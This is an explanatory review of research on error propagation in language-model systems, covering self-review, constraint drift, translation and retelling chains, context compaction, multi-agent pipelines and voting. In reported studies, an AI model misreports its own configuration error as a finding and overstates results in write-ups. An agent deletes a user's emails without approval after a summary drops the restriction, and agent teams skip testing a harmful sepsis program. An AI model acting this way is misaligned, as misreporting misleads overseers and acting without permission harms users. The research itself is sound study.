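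This may partly explain the disappointing results of self-correction that Han and colleagues describe. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, cites an experiment by Stechly and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers. Large gains required a reliable external verifier, and how detailed the criticism was made little difference. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are probably better reviewers.

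Models still miss their own errors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own work. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion fitted the data, so rereading it would not have revealed the problem. In another Epoch project, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated the results.

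Another problem is *self-preference*, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* as a model scoring its own outputs above others' when people consider them equally good. Without the comparison to human judgements, a model that chose its own answer because it was better would look biased. The researchers found that leading models of the time had this bias and some ability to recognise their own text. To test whether recognition causes preference, they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B to be better or worse at recognising their own outputs and measured the change in preference.

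*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes the link with recognition as only correlational and discusses other explanations. A model may favour text that is familiar to it, or it may both write in and reward a style that it rates as good. Whatever the cause, a model that selects among drafts in its own style will tend to keep that style, along with any errors that usually accompany it.

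More capable models still seem to have this problem. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) reports that stronger models are better judges but overestimate their own accuracy. Altering the text to disguise who wrote it made judges more accurate, though not every alteration worked.

### Errors without a contradiction

A contradiction is an error that anyone can find without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, so counting these cases gives the minimum number of times the models agree on something false.

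But if both models accept only "larger", they are consistent with themselves and with each other. Their answers have the same pattern as those of two models that accept only "smaller". More answers of this kind cannot show which pair is right unless somebody knows which claim is true or assumes something about how errors occur. Checking for contradictions can therefore prove that a set of outputs contains errors, but not that the outputs are correct.

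Gorbett and colleagues measured how much this check misses. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test set. On three of the four sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. On the fourth, which consisted of simple statements like the ones about sixty-one, fewer than 3% were. The models had to answer yes or no immediately, without reasoning, so these rates may be higher than in normal use. The researchers also note that a system trained to treat opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so the check misses almost all of its remaining errors.

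A related failure can occur within one conversation. Suppose a user tells a scheduling assistant that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday. The assistant records this correctly but later proposes a timetable that has Bob working that day. The recorded requirements don't contradict each other, but the timetable breaks one of them. Kawada calls this "satisfiable drift" and built a benchmark, DRIFT-Bench, to measure it.

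The benchmark has 816 test problems about scheduling, seating plans and logic puzzles. Each lasts four to ten turns, with one to three new requirements per turn. After every turn, software adds the new requirements to a running list, or ledger. A program called a *solver* then checks whether all the requirements in the ledger can hold at once and whether the model's answer satisfies them. Kawada tested four open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

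The best method, MUS-Repair, reported failures to the model and allowed it up to two more attempts. It raised accuracy by 1.8 to 15.0 percentage points over the best alternative for each model. Of the remaining errors, 98% to 100% were answers that broke a consistent ledger.

That percentage is less surprising than it sounds, because Kawada designed every problem so that all of its requirements could hold together. A ledger could therefore contradict itself only through mistakes in building it. Such contradictions occurred 212 times with Qwen3-32B and at most four times with each of the other models, whereas answers conflicted with the ledger thousands of times for every model. The result shows that checking the ledger alone would have missed nearly all of the errors in these tasks, but it does not show how often models contradict themselves in ordinary conversation.

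Accuracy also fell steeply during the conversations. With MUS-Repair, gpt-oss-120b answered correctly 93% of the time at turn one and 40% at turn ten. Kawada attributes this to models forgetting earlier commitments. However, the puzzles also get harder as requirements accumulate, with about twelve on average by the last turn. None of the four methods compared gives a model all the requirements at once in a new conversation, so the effects of forgetting and difficulty are hard to separate.

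The repair messages were external signals because they came from the solver, but they varied in detail. When the ledger was inconsistent, the message listed a smallest set of requirements that could not all be met at once. When an answer conflicted with the ledger, the message reported the conflict but did not identify the broken requirement. After this second kind of message, Qwen3-8B produced a correct answer only 4% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 33% of the time. Kawada proposes that future versions name the broken requirements, which the solver could find by testing the answer against each item in the ledger.

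## Text retold from model to model

In a retelling chain, each model receives the previous model's version of a text and an instruction such as "translate this" or "rephrase this", but not the original text. Small open models can turn a true news story into a false one within ten rounds. Stronger models preserve much more but still lose or alter a lot over long chains, including when an agent repeatedly summarises its own notes.

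### One step of a retelling

In one example from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B translated a short British news item into Thai and back into English 100 times. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000.

After two rounds the story was still mostly right, but the slabs had become a single slab, the car was damaged instead of written off, and its value was now "up to" £50,000. The first change probably happened because Thai nouns have no plural form, so a model translating back into English often has to guess whether there was one slab or several. When the text leaves a detail open, the model fills in whatever its training makes probable.

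The next model receives "a stone slab" with no sign that the number was a guess. The guessed words read as fluently as the rest. The model has no original to compare them with, and its weights are unlikely to contain the number of slabs on this lorry.

By round 10, a bus had received a $50,000 fine after a large rock fell off it. The number was the same, but it now described the fine instead of the car, and the pounds had become dollars. By round 50, the rock had hit the bus, there had been an explosion, and the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. By round 100, the compensation went to a small car, though each version still reads roughly like a news item.

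### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed and colleagues ran this procedure on 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B translated each document from English into one of six other languages and back, up to 100 times. The researchers prompted the model to preserve all of the original meaning.

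The researchers measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a text into small factual claims and calculates the proportion that a reference text supports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each claim against the original document. A retelling that omits facts can still score well if the rest is accurate, so the score mainly measures how much false content the chain has added.

The table gives the average gradient of this score for the news stories. More negative numbers mean faster loss.

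| Language in between | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These numbers cannot be average losses per round over the whole chain, because a score between 0 and 1 cannot fall by 0.018 a hundred times. They are more useful for ranking the languages. The standard errors are at least half the size of the estimates, but Thai was the worst language for both models in all three collections.

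Mohamed and colleagues expected languages that resemble English to preserve more, and French, German and Dutch did. They suggest that the amount of each language in a model's training text explains the differences. The Vietnamese results fit this explanation better than one based on script, because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, yet Mistral lost accuracy slightly faster through Vietnamese than through Chinese in every collection.

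Mixing models did not make their errors cancel out. When the program chose Llama or Mistral at random for each translation, the gradient through Thai was −0.035, close to Mistral's alone. Through French, the mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone. This is expected because a later model cannot undo an error without access to the earlier version of the text.

Chains that passed through both French and Thai in each round lost accuracy very quickly. Their average score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100, so nearly all of the loss came in the first ten. Adding Chinese and German lowered the ten-round score only slightly, to 0.054, even though each round then contained five translations instead of three. Adding a somewhat larger model, Gemma-2-9B, to the French and Thai chains raised the ten-round score to 0.075, but all three kinds of chain ended at 0.04.

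Accuracy also fell when the same models repeatedly rephrased 30 of the news stories in English, with instructions to keep the full meaning. The decline was steadier than with translation and had not clearly levelled off by round 100. Accuracy fell least with Llama and most with a mixture of all three models.

Two settings reduced the loss. One was *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word. Llama's accuracy through French then fell slightly in the first two rounds and stayed level afterwards, probably because a chain with almost no randomness soon reaches a sentence that translates back to itself, so the existing error remains but stops growing.

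At higher temperatures the text kept changing. In one story, European football's governing body had fined the English and Irish associations because fans booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 rounds, these details remained at near-zero temperature, but in the version produced at a temperature of 0.75, the anthems themselves had been judged offensive.

The other setting was the prompt. Llama preserved more when the prompt explicitly told it not to add, omit or modify any details than when it simply asked for a translation. Both changes make each step lose less of the original, but neither gives the chain any new information about it.

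### Attractors and instructions

Some properties of a text change in a predictable direction, whatever the original text was like. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. In each chain, the task was to rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, and ran five chains for each combination of text, model and task. Software measured each output's toxicity (how rude or abusive it was), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

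The researchers looked for *attractors*, values towards which a property moves from many different starting points. For each property, they fitted a straight line,

final value = *a* + *s* × initial value.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running one chain after another moves the property towards an attractor, *a*/(1 − *s*), which is stronger the closer *s* is to 0. As an invented example, if *a* is 400 characters and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would have 600 after the first chain and 520 after the second.

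Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. This is a weak result by itself, since any slope between −1 and 1 counts, but the differences in strength are informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. The pull towards an attractor was strongest for "continue", weaker for "take inspiration" and weakest for "rephrase". With a looser instruction, the output depends less on the text and more on the model's tendencies. This resembles the convergence to a prior in iterated learning, although Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors.

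Attractors also differed between models. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. The first step did not always indicate where a chain would end up. On the "take inspiration" task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. None of the four measures assesses accuracy, so they would not detect the error if a chain made an insulting but true report polite and false.

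Results can also depend heavily on whether researchers tell the models to be accurate. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, makes this objection to a rumour experiment that another group published in 2025. That group told 15 agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible and reported that the message survived well. The review repeated the experiment with the original instruction, with no instruction about accuracy, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible.

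Similarity to the original message fell faster without the accuracy instruction. The difference was small but statistically significant, with a regression coefficient of 0.011. The estimated difference between the neutral chains and the deliberately inaccurate ones was four times as large, at 0.044, but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079). The review takes this lack of a significant difference as a sign that models naturally distort messages. That conclusion seems too strong, because the result does not show that a neutral prompt is as bad as asking for errors.

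Telling a model to be accurate is a sensible precaution when building a system. The objection about prompts matters more when comparing experiments. Mohamed and colleagues' models distorted the stories despite instructions to preserve the meaning, so a careless prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

### Stronger models

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a much more capable model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city called Riverside that plans to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million, and marked 26 details in it. They then ran 100 chains of 100 steps. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The final texts were about 50 words long.

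Some kinds of detail survived much better than others. The name Riverside was in every final text, and sums of money and quantities usually lasted. The 6–3 council vote survived in 30% of chains. Half of the hedges, such as a councillor's view that the budget was "likely to increase", disappeared within one step. Percentages and quotations also disappeared early. In a separate test, an article attributed three views on data privacy to different people, and an average of only 0.91 of the three survived.

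The chains mostly deleted details instead of inventing new ones, unlike in the lorry story. This may reflect the instruction as much as the better model, because the prompt asked each agent to "share the important parts" of the message, and leaving out a councillor's caveat roughly follows that instruction. When the researchers finally asked the model to write the message up for a human reader, the average number of details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8. Neither the short text nor the model's weights contained the missing facts about the invented city.

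In a second experiment, repeated retelling made tentative claims firmer and overconfident ones milder. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a certainty scale from 0 to 10, and after 100 steps they had all converged to around 4.4. A reader of the final text would therefore learn very little about how certain the original author was. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

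Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested chains in which the model was supposed to preserve everything. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and music notation. Each editing task is paired with its reverse. For example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the result with the original. Each step is a new session in which the model sees the current documents but not the earlier versions.

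After 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models tested had an average similarity score of about 75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. In longer chains of 100 edits, GPT 5.4 fell below 60% and was still declining. About 80% of the damage came from occasional steps that lowered the score by at least ten points, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains had no such step in 20 edits. A short test can therefore make a model look safe by ending before its first serious failure.

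Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the leading ones mainly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are probably harder for a user to notice than deletions, because a ledger with the right number of entries looks complete. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

Models have improved quickly on this test. GPT-4o scored only 14.7%, and Laban and colleagues say the version of GPT 5.4 they used came 16 months after their version of GPT-4o. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may well do better.

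### An agent that summarises its own notes

A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent works on a long task, its software often replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. This is called *compaction*, and the agent then continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the next compaction summarizes a context that already contains the previous summary, so it can only discard more of the original history.

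*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent complies at first. Then compaction produces a summary that omits the restriction and describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asks it to continue, the agent deletes ten emails without approval, which looks correct from the summary alone. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) notes that an agent has little reason to look for missing information if it does not know that any is missing.

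Instructions about how to work seem especially vulnerable. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of users' requirements. The summaries lost only 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In a separate experiment, an agent received three rules once, at the start of a long task. On average, 0.92 categories of rule were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

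Results of calculations can survive much better. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that, in data-analysis tasks, most models kept 92% to 100% of their computed values each time they rewrote their memory. The effect on accuracy varied. Agents that tended to give up early did 2.5 percentage points better on the longest tasks than on their other tasks, but lost 8 points on short ones, where there was little to compress. Even small losses can add up. An agent that lost 8% of its values at each rewrite and never recomputed any would have 43% of them left after ten rewrites.

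One remedy is to keep the original text and look things up in it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B read a long document containing twelve facts. When the model repeatedly replaced its notes with a summary, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts at the end. When the software archived the original passages and retrieved the relevant ones for each question, recall stayed near 95%. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a very small model, and a stronger one would probably write better summaries.

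*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and separated the effect of writing a short summary from the effect of summarising summaries. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player had to set two dials to match the states of two lamps, then press buttons in the right order before time ran out. Each game's rules fitted into 300 characters, and agents given these rules almost always scored highly.

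In the basic chain, eight agents played one attempt each. Each then wrote the next agent a note of at most 300 characters, using only its own attempt and the note it had received. Every agent also saw how the game responded to its actions, so the chain was not closed. Scores rose slowly along the chain. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent with a full memory did on its fourth attempt.

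Liu then varied what the agents could read. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of five over the last four attempts, on the ten games where the basic chain lost the most.

| What the next player received | What the writer of the note could read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
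| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own full memory (one agent throughout) | No note | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss as long as the new agent received the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Letting the writer see the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, each on its ten worst games. Choosing the worst games probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, but GPT-6.1 Sol still recovered about 60% across all 56 games. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered 40% on its worst games, and for this model a single short summary of the full record caused about as much loss as repeated summarising.

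When a note written by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. Some rules could be worked out only by comparing several attempts, and by then the chain had discarded the earlier observations. Errors were fairly rare, but 60% of wrong statements reappeared in the next note.

Changing the instructions for writing notes hardly helped, but allowing longer notes did. Liu told GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the old note instead of writing a new one, and to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. With notes limited to 300 characters, these instructions produced scores of 1.98 and 1.57, compared with 1.65 for the plain request. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for observations not yet explained.

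## Errors passed down a line of specialised agents

Developers often split a long job among several agents, each with its own instructions. One agent might collect figures, the next analyse them and a third write a report. In the simplest model of such a line, each of *n* steps is right with probability 1 − *e*, errors are independent, and no later step repairs a mistake. The whole job is then right with probability

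(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With a 1% error rate per step, a chain of four steps succeeds 96% of the time, but a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To have an even chance of completing a million steps, a chain would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million per step.

Real lines of agents can do better or worse than this. If each step also repaired an existing error with probability 0.2, the chance of being right would settle at 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, instead of falling towards zero. But one wrong total can spoil every calculation that uses it. An error can also change form between agents, so that a check that would have caught it earlier no longer does.

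### How a wrong number becomes a conclusion

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied changes of form in a line of four agents that wrote financial reports. All four ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The Researcher extracted figures from company filings, the Analyst calculated ratios and yearly changes, the Writer turned the analysis into a few hundred words of prose, and the Reviewer checked the result for consistency. Each agent after the Researcher saw only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

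In one example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise on the previous year. The Writer then describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer can only check the report for internal consistency, and approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

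At the start, anyone with the filing could have caught the error by comparing two numbers. To check the 8.3%, they would have to find both years' costs and redo the calculation. The supply chain explanation is even harder to check because it isn't a number.

Singh and Pawar used a program to plant 346 false numbers in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. To look for the errors after every stage, they had GPT-4o read the text for suspicious claims without seeing the correct answers, and separately used a simple program to compare the numbers with reference values.

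| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when figures turned into calculations and calculations into prose. The Reviewer's step made little difference either way.

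Both methods missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final version. Singh and Pawar count all of these as surviving, but some may no longer have been in the text, because a short report leaves out figures. In a second pipeline they tested, about 39% of the false numbers had disappeared by the end without any checking. They also describe the loss of detectability as nearly irreversible, which seems too strong. Their detailed counts include 93 errors that both methods missed after at least one had found them, and 23 of those were detected again at a later stage.

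A better model would find more of the errors, but probably not all of them. Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest of the models that Singh and Pawar tested on the Researcher's text, found 98% of the false percentages but only 86% of the false dollar amounts. A wrong cost figure for a company of Boeing's size can be plausible, and then a model can detect the error only by checking the filing.

### Checks at each handoff

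The second pipeline used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and an external check, a program that compared numbers with reference values. Without the check, 60.7% of the false numbers survived to the final report. Running it once at the end lowered that to 58.4%, and running it at each of the three handoffs between agents lowered it to 16.2%.

Singh and Pawar attribute this difference to timing alone. But the handoff checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report an error, because no agent came after it. A fairer comparison would have let the final check send the report back for correction.

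The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the false numbers, and all three checks together caught only 76.9%. The third check caught 10.7%, and Singh and Pawar conclude from this that 89.3% of errors escape once they are embedded in prose. But the 10.7% is a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% of them were still in the text for the third check to find.

They also multiply the three checks' escape rates to predict how many errors would get through, which assumes that each check misses errors independently. On that assumption, the three checks together would have caught 89% of errors. The actual share was well below that because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already caught.

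Compared with the single final check, the handoff checks raised the proportion of reports free of planted errors from 20.0% to 68.6%, but the average quality score fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. In about a third of the cases where a check caught a false number, the next agent removed it without putting in the correct one. The scoring model rated reports only on internal consistency, so a smooth report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a missing one.

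### When later agents repair errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that answers contained fewer unsupported claims as they passed from agent to agent. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based partly on reference facts and partly on a judge model. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which they scored separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

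Part of this fall probably comes from changing models. The published averages fit a design in which GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. A further comparison of all six orders helps to separate the effect of revision from the effect of changing models. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, compared with about 0.42 when GPT-5.3 came first, and its accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions. Revision therefore seems to have removed unsupported claims, but the improvement was only a little over half of what the main result suggests.

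Jamshidi and colleagues also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The receiving agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as unsupported as before, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, it spoiled or needlessly removed a claim that had been right. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score without adding correct information, which may be why the answers did not become more accurate. A single model with retrieved documents was more accurate than the three-agent chain, scoring 0.80 to 0.82 in the paper's two comparisons.

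The results plausibly differ from those of the financial pipeline because every agent here received the original question and all the earlier answers, not just the latest text. The topics were also familiar, so a model could correct mistakes using what it had learned in training, which it could rarely do for a figure in a company's accounts.

### How one claim reaches every agent

When agents do not all work in a single line, one false claim can reach several of them at once. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines *false consensus* as the share of agents that adopt a false claim staying above a set threshold for several rounds. An agent adopts a claim by repeating it or relying on it in its own work.

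They model the spread much as epidemiologists model a disease. Let *β* be the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading it in one other agent's message, and *δ* the probability that an agent drops it again in a given round. A table *A* records which agents read which others' messages. When few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

*β* *ρ*(*A*) > *δ*,

where *ρ*(*A*) is the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how densely the messages circulate. For five agents that all read one another, *ρ*(*A*) is 4. Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025 for groups of this kind, which puts the left side at about 1.5, far above the threshold.

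The criterion is less useful for a pipeline. If no message returns to an earlier agent, *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the criterion predicts no growth. But a false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last, as the Boeing example shows.

To measure how errors spread, Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for coordinating agents. In each, they gave the first agent instructions containing an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some set-ups that included a reviewer. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, the notice reached every agent when it started with the central agent, but when it started with a worker it reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

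These results show that a claim can spread far when it has the authority of an agent's instructions. But when Xie and colleagues inserted an ordinary false claim directly as a message, it rarely affected the final output, although in one set-up it did so in 47% of runs.

They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, because a correction at step 2 followed an average of 1.0 round containing the error, while a correction at step 6 followed 3.9. A later correction would follow more rounds containing the error in any case, so these figures do not show that agents resist it more.

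They also tested software that splits each message into separate claims, checks them, and returns false ones to the agent for rewriting. Its three versions kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% to 94% of runs on average. Checking achieved little in a separate test where the software could not block or return claims. Only 3.1% of those runs stayed free of the false claim, against 2.2% with no protection.

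### Why agents do not check one another

Even agents that could check the whole job often don't do so. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, and no program could meet both. In the team version, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

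The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The difference was therefore larger for more capable models on this task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders may fail to help when others are present. A model checked the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for these behaviours.

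That analysis alone cannot prove the cause, because agents that test more may also be more careful in other ways. Attempts to fix the problem provide stronger evidence. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents.

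The evidence for this explanation was weaker on a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles. There the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap. The study also included only Claude models, and it measured a trade-off between safety and other goals rather than factual errors. Still, the same thing could easily happen with facts, because an agent assigned to turn an analysis into prose has little reason to recalculate the figures.

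Access to information is a separate problem. The Reviewer in the financial pipeline could not have verified Boeing's costs, however carefully it read, because it did not have the filing. The coding agents had the files and could have run the complete program, but nobody had assigned them to do so.

### A million steps without an error

A very long chain can run without errors under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves.

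Their system, MAKER, used separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini for each move. The model received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next step. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

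To see why this works, suppose that a single answer is right with probability *p*, that answers are independent, and that all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If each step is correct with probability *p* = 0.99, a million-step run without voting would almost certainly fail. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and requiring a lead of four gives about 99%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer chains would need only slightly more votes per step.

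The voting here works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini never made an error on the same position. But in the full run, one position took 18 rounds of sampling to resolve. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. Without this filter, the first two answers for a position were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent.

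The puzzle also suits the method. It divides into tiny steps of a known kind, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied a correct strategy, so the model never had to devise a plan. The position of the disks contains everything the next step needs, whereas a summary may leave something out. The system can count votes by checking whether two answers are identical, which would not work for differently worded paragraphs. The researchers also knew the correct moves, so they could measure the error rate beforehand and use it to choose *k*.

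Few of these conditions hold in the financial pipeline. Voting can correct an error made at the current step, but not one already in the input. If the Researcher has reported costs of $71.2 billion, a hundred Analysts would probably all arrive at the same 8.3% rise.

### Comparing arrangements of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is the largest comparison of arrangements here. It is by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied shared wrong answers. It compares single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, giving both the same tools and matching limits on computation. The tests covered nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the average change in success relative to a single agent for three of the task sets.

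| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Error amplification | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Not at all; a program joins their outputs | 17.2 | +57% | −70% | −15% |
| Decentralised | All with one another | 7.8 | +75% | −42% | −5% |
| Hybrid | With a coordinator and some with one another | 5.1 | +73% | −39% | −2% |
| Centralised | Only with a coordinator | 4.4 | +81% | −50% | −3% |

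Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figures from records of the agents' work, as a measure of how much extra computation coordination failures caused. The figures do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. For example, independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so their failure rates were 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.

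Amplification also doesn't explain the results well. The centralised arrangement had the lowest amplification but did worse at planning than the hybrid and decentralised ones. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of each system, such as its efficiency, amplification no longer significantly predicted success. The independent arrangement is also a poor test of voting, because the program that joined the outputs did not compare them.

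The nature of the task mattered more. In the financial tasks, agents could study filings, news and business operations at the same time, and a coordinator could then combine their results. None of those agents had to build on another's mistakes. The Minecraft tasks required making objects in a fixed order of steps. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, place the materials and make it in three turns. Teams had separate agents find the recipe and check the materials, which used up their limited computation on messages about a very short task.

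Across all six task sets, using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Extra agents tended to lower success where a single agent already solved more than about 45% of tasks, but there were exceptions. On a set of office tasks, for example, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and the decentralised teams 66.4%. If the general pattern holds for newer models, which succeed alone more often, fewer tasks will benefit from adding agents.

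## Discussion among agents: agreement without added accuracy

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. This is meant to catch mistakes. Debate usually makes agents agree more, but in most comparisons, which used small or older models, it was no more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers, and sometimes less accurate. The exceptions mostly involve agents with some way of telling better answers from worse ones, often because researchers trained them on questions with known answers.

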